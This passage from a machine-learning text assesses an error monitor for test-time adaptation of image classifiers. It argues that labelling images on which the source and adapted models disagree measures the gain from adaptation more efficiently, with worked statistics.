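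The monitor also needs labelled clean data throughout, because it tests each new version of the model on that data to reset the threshold. Schirmer and colleagues report that the monitor detects real rises in error and raises no false alarms across a range of methods, datasets and shifts.

It is of limited use for deciding whether to adapt, for two reasons. First, it compares the model's error with the source model's error on clean images. A ResNet-50 misclassifies more than half of ImageNet-R with or without adaptation, so an alarm would be correct in both cases and would not show whether adaptation was helping. Second, the bound applies to the average error since the start of the stream, so a late collapse shows up slowly. If a model misclassifies 30% of images for 600 batches and then every image for the next 100, its average error is still only 40%.

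A few labels can measure the gain from adaptation, which these monitors can't. The most efficient images to label are those where the source and adapted models disagree, since only those affect the gain. Suppose the models disagree on a quarter of the stream, and 100 of those images are labelled. If the adapted model is right on 45, the source model on 25 and neither on 30, the estimated gain is a quarter of 20 points, or 5 points, with a standard error of about 2 points. Labelling 100 images at random would give a standard error of about 4 points.
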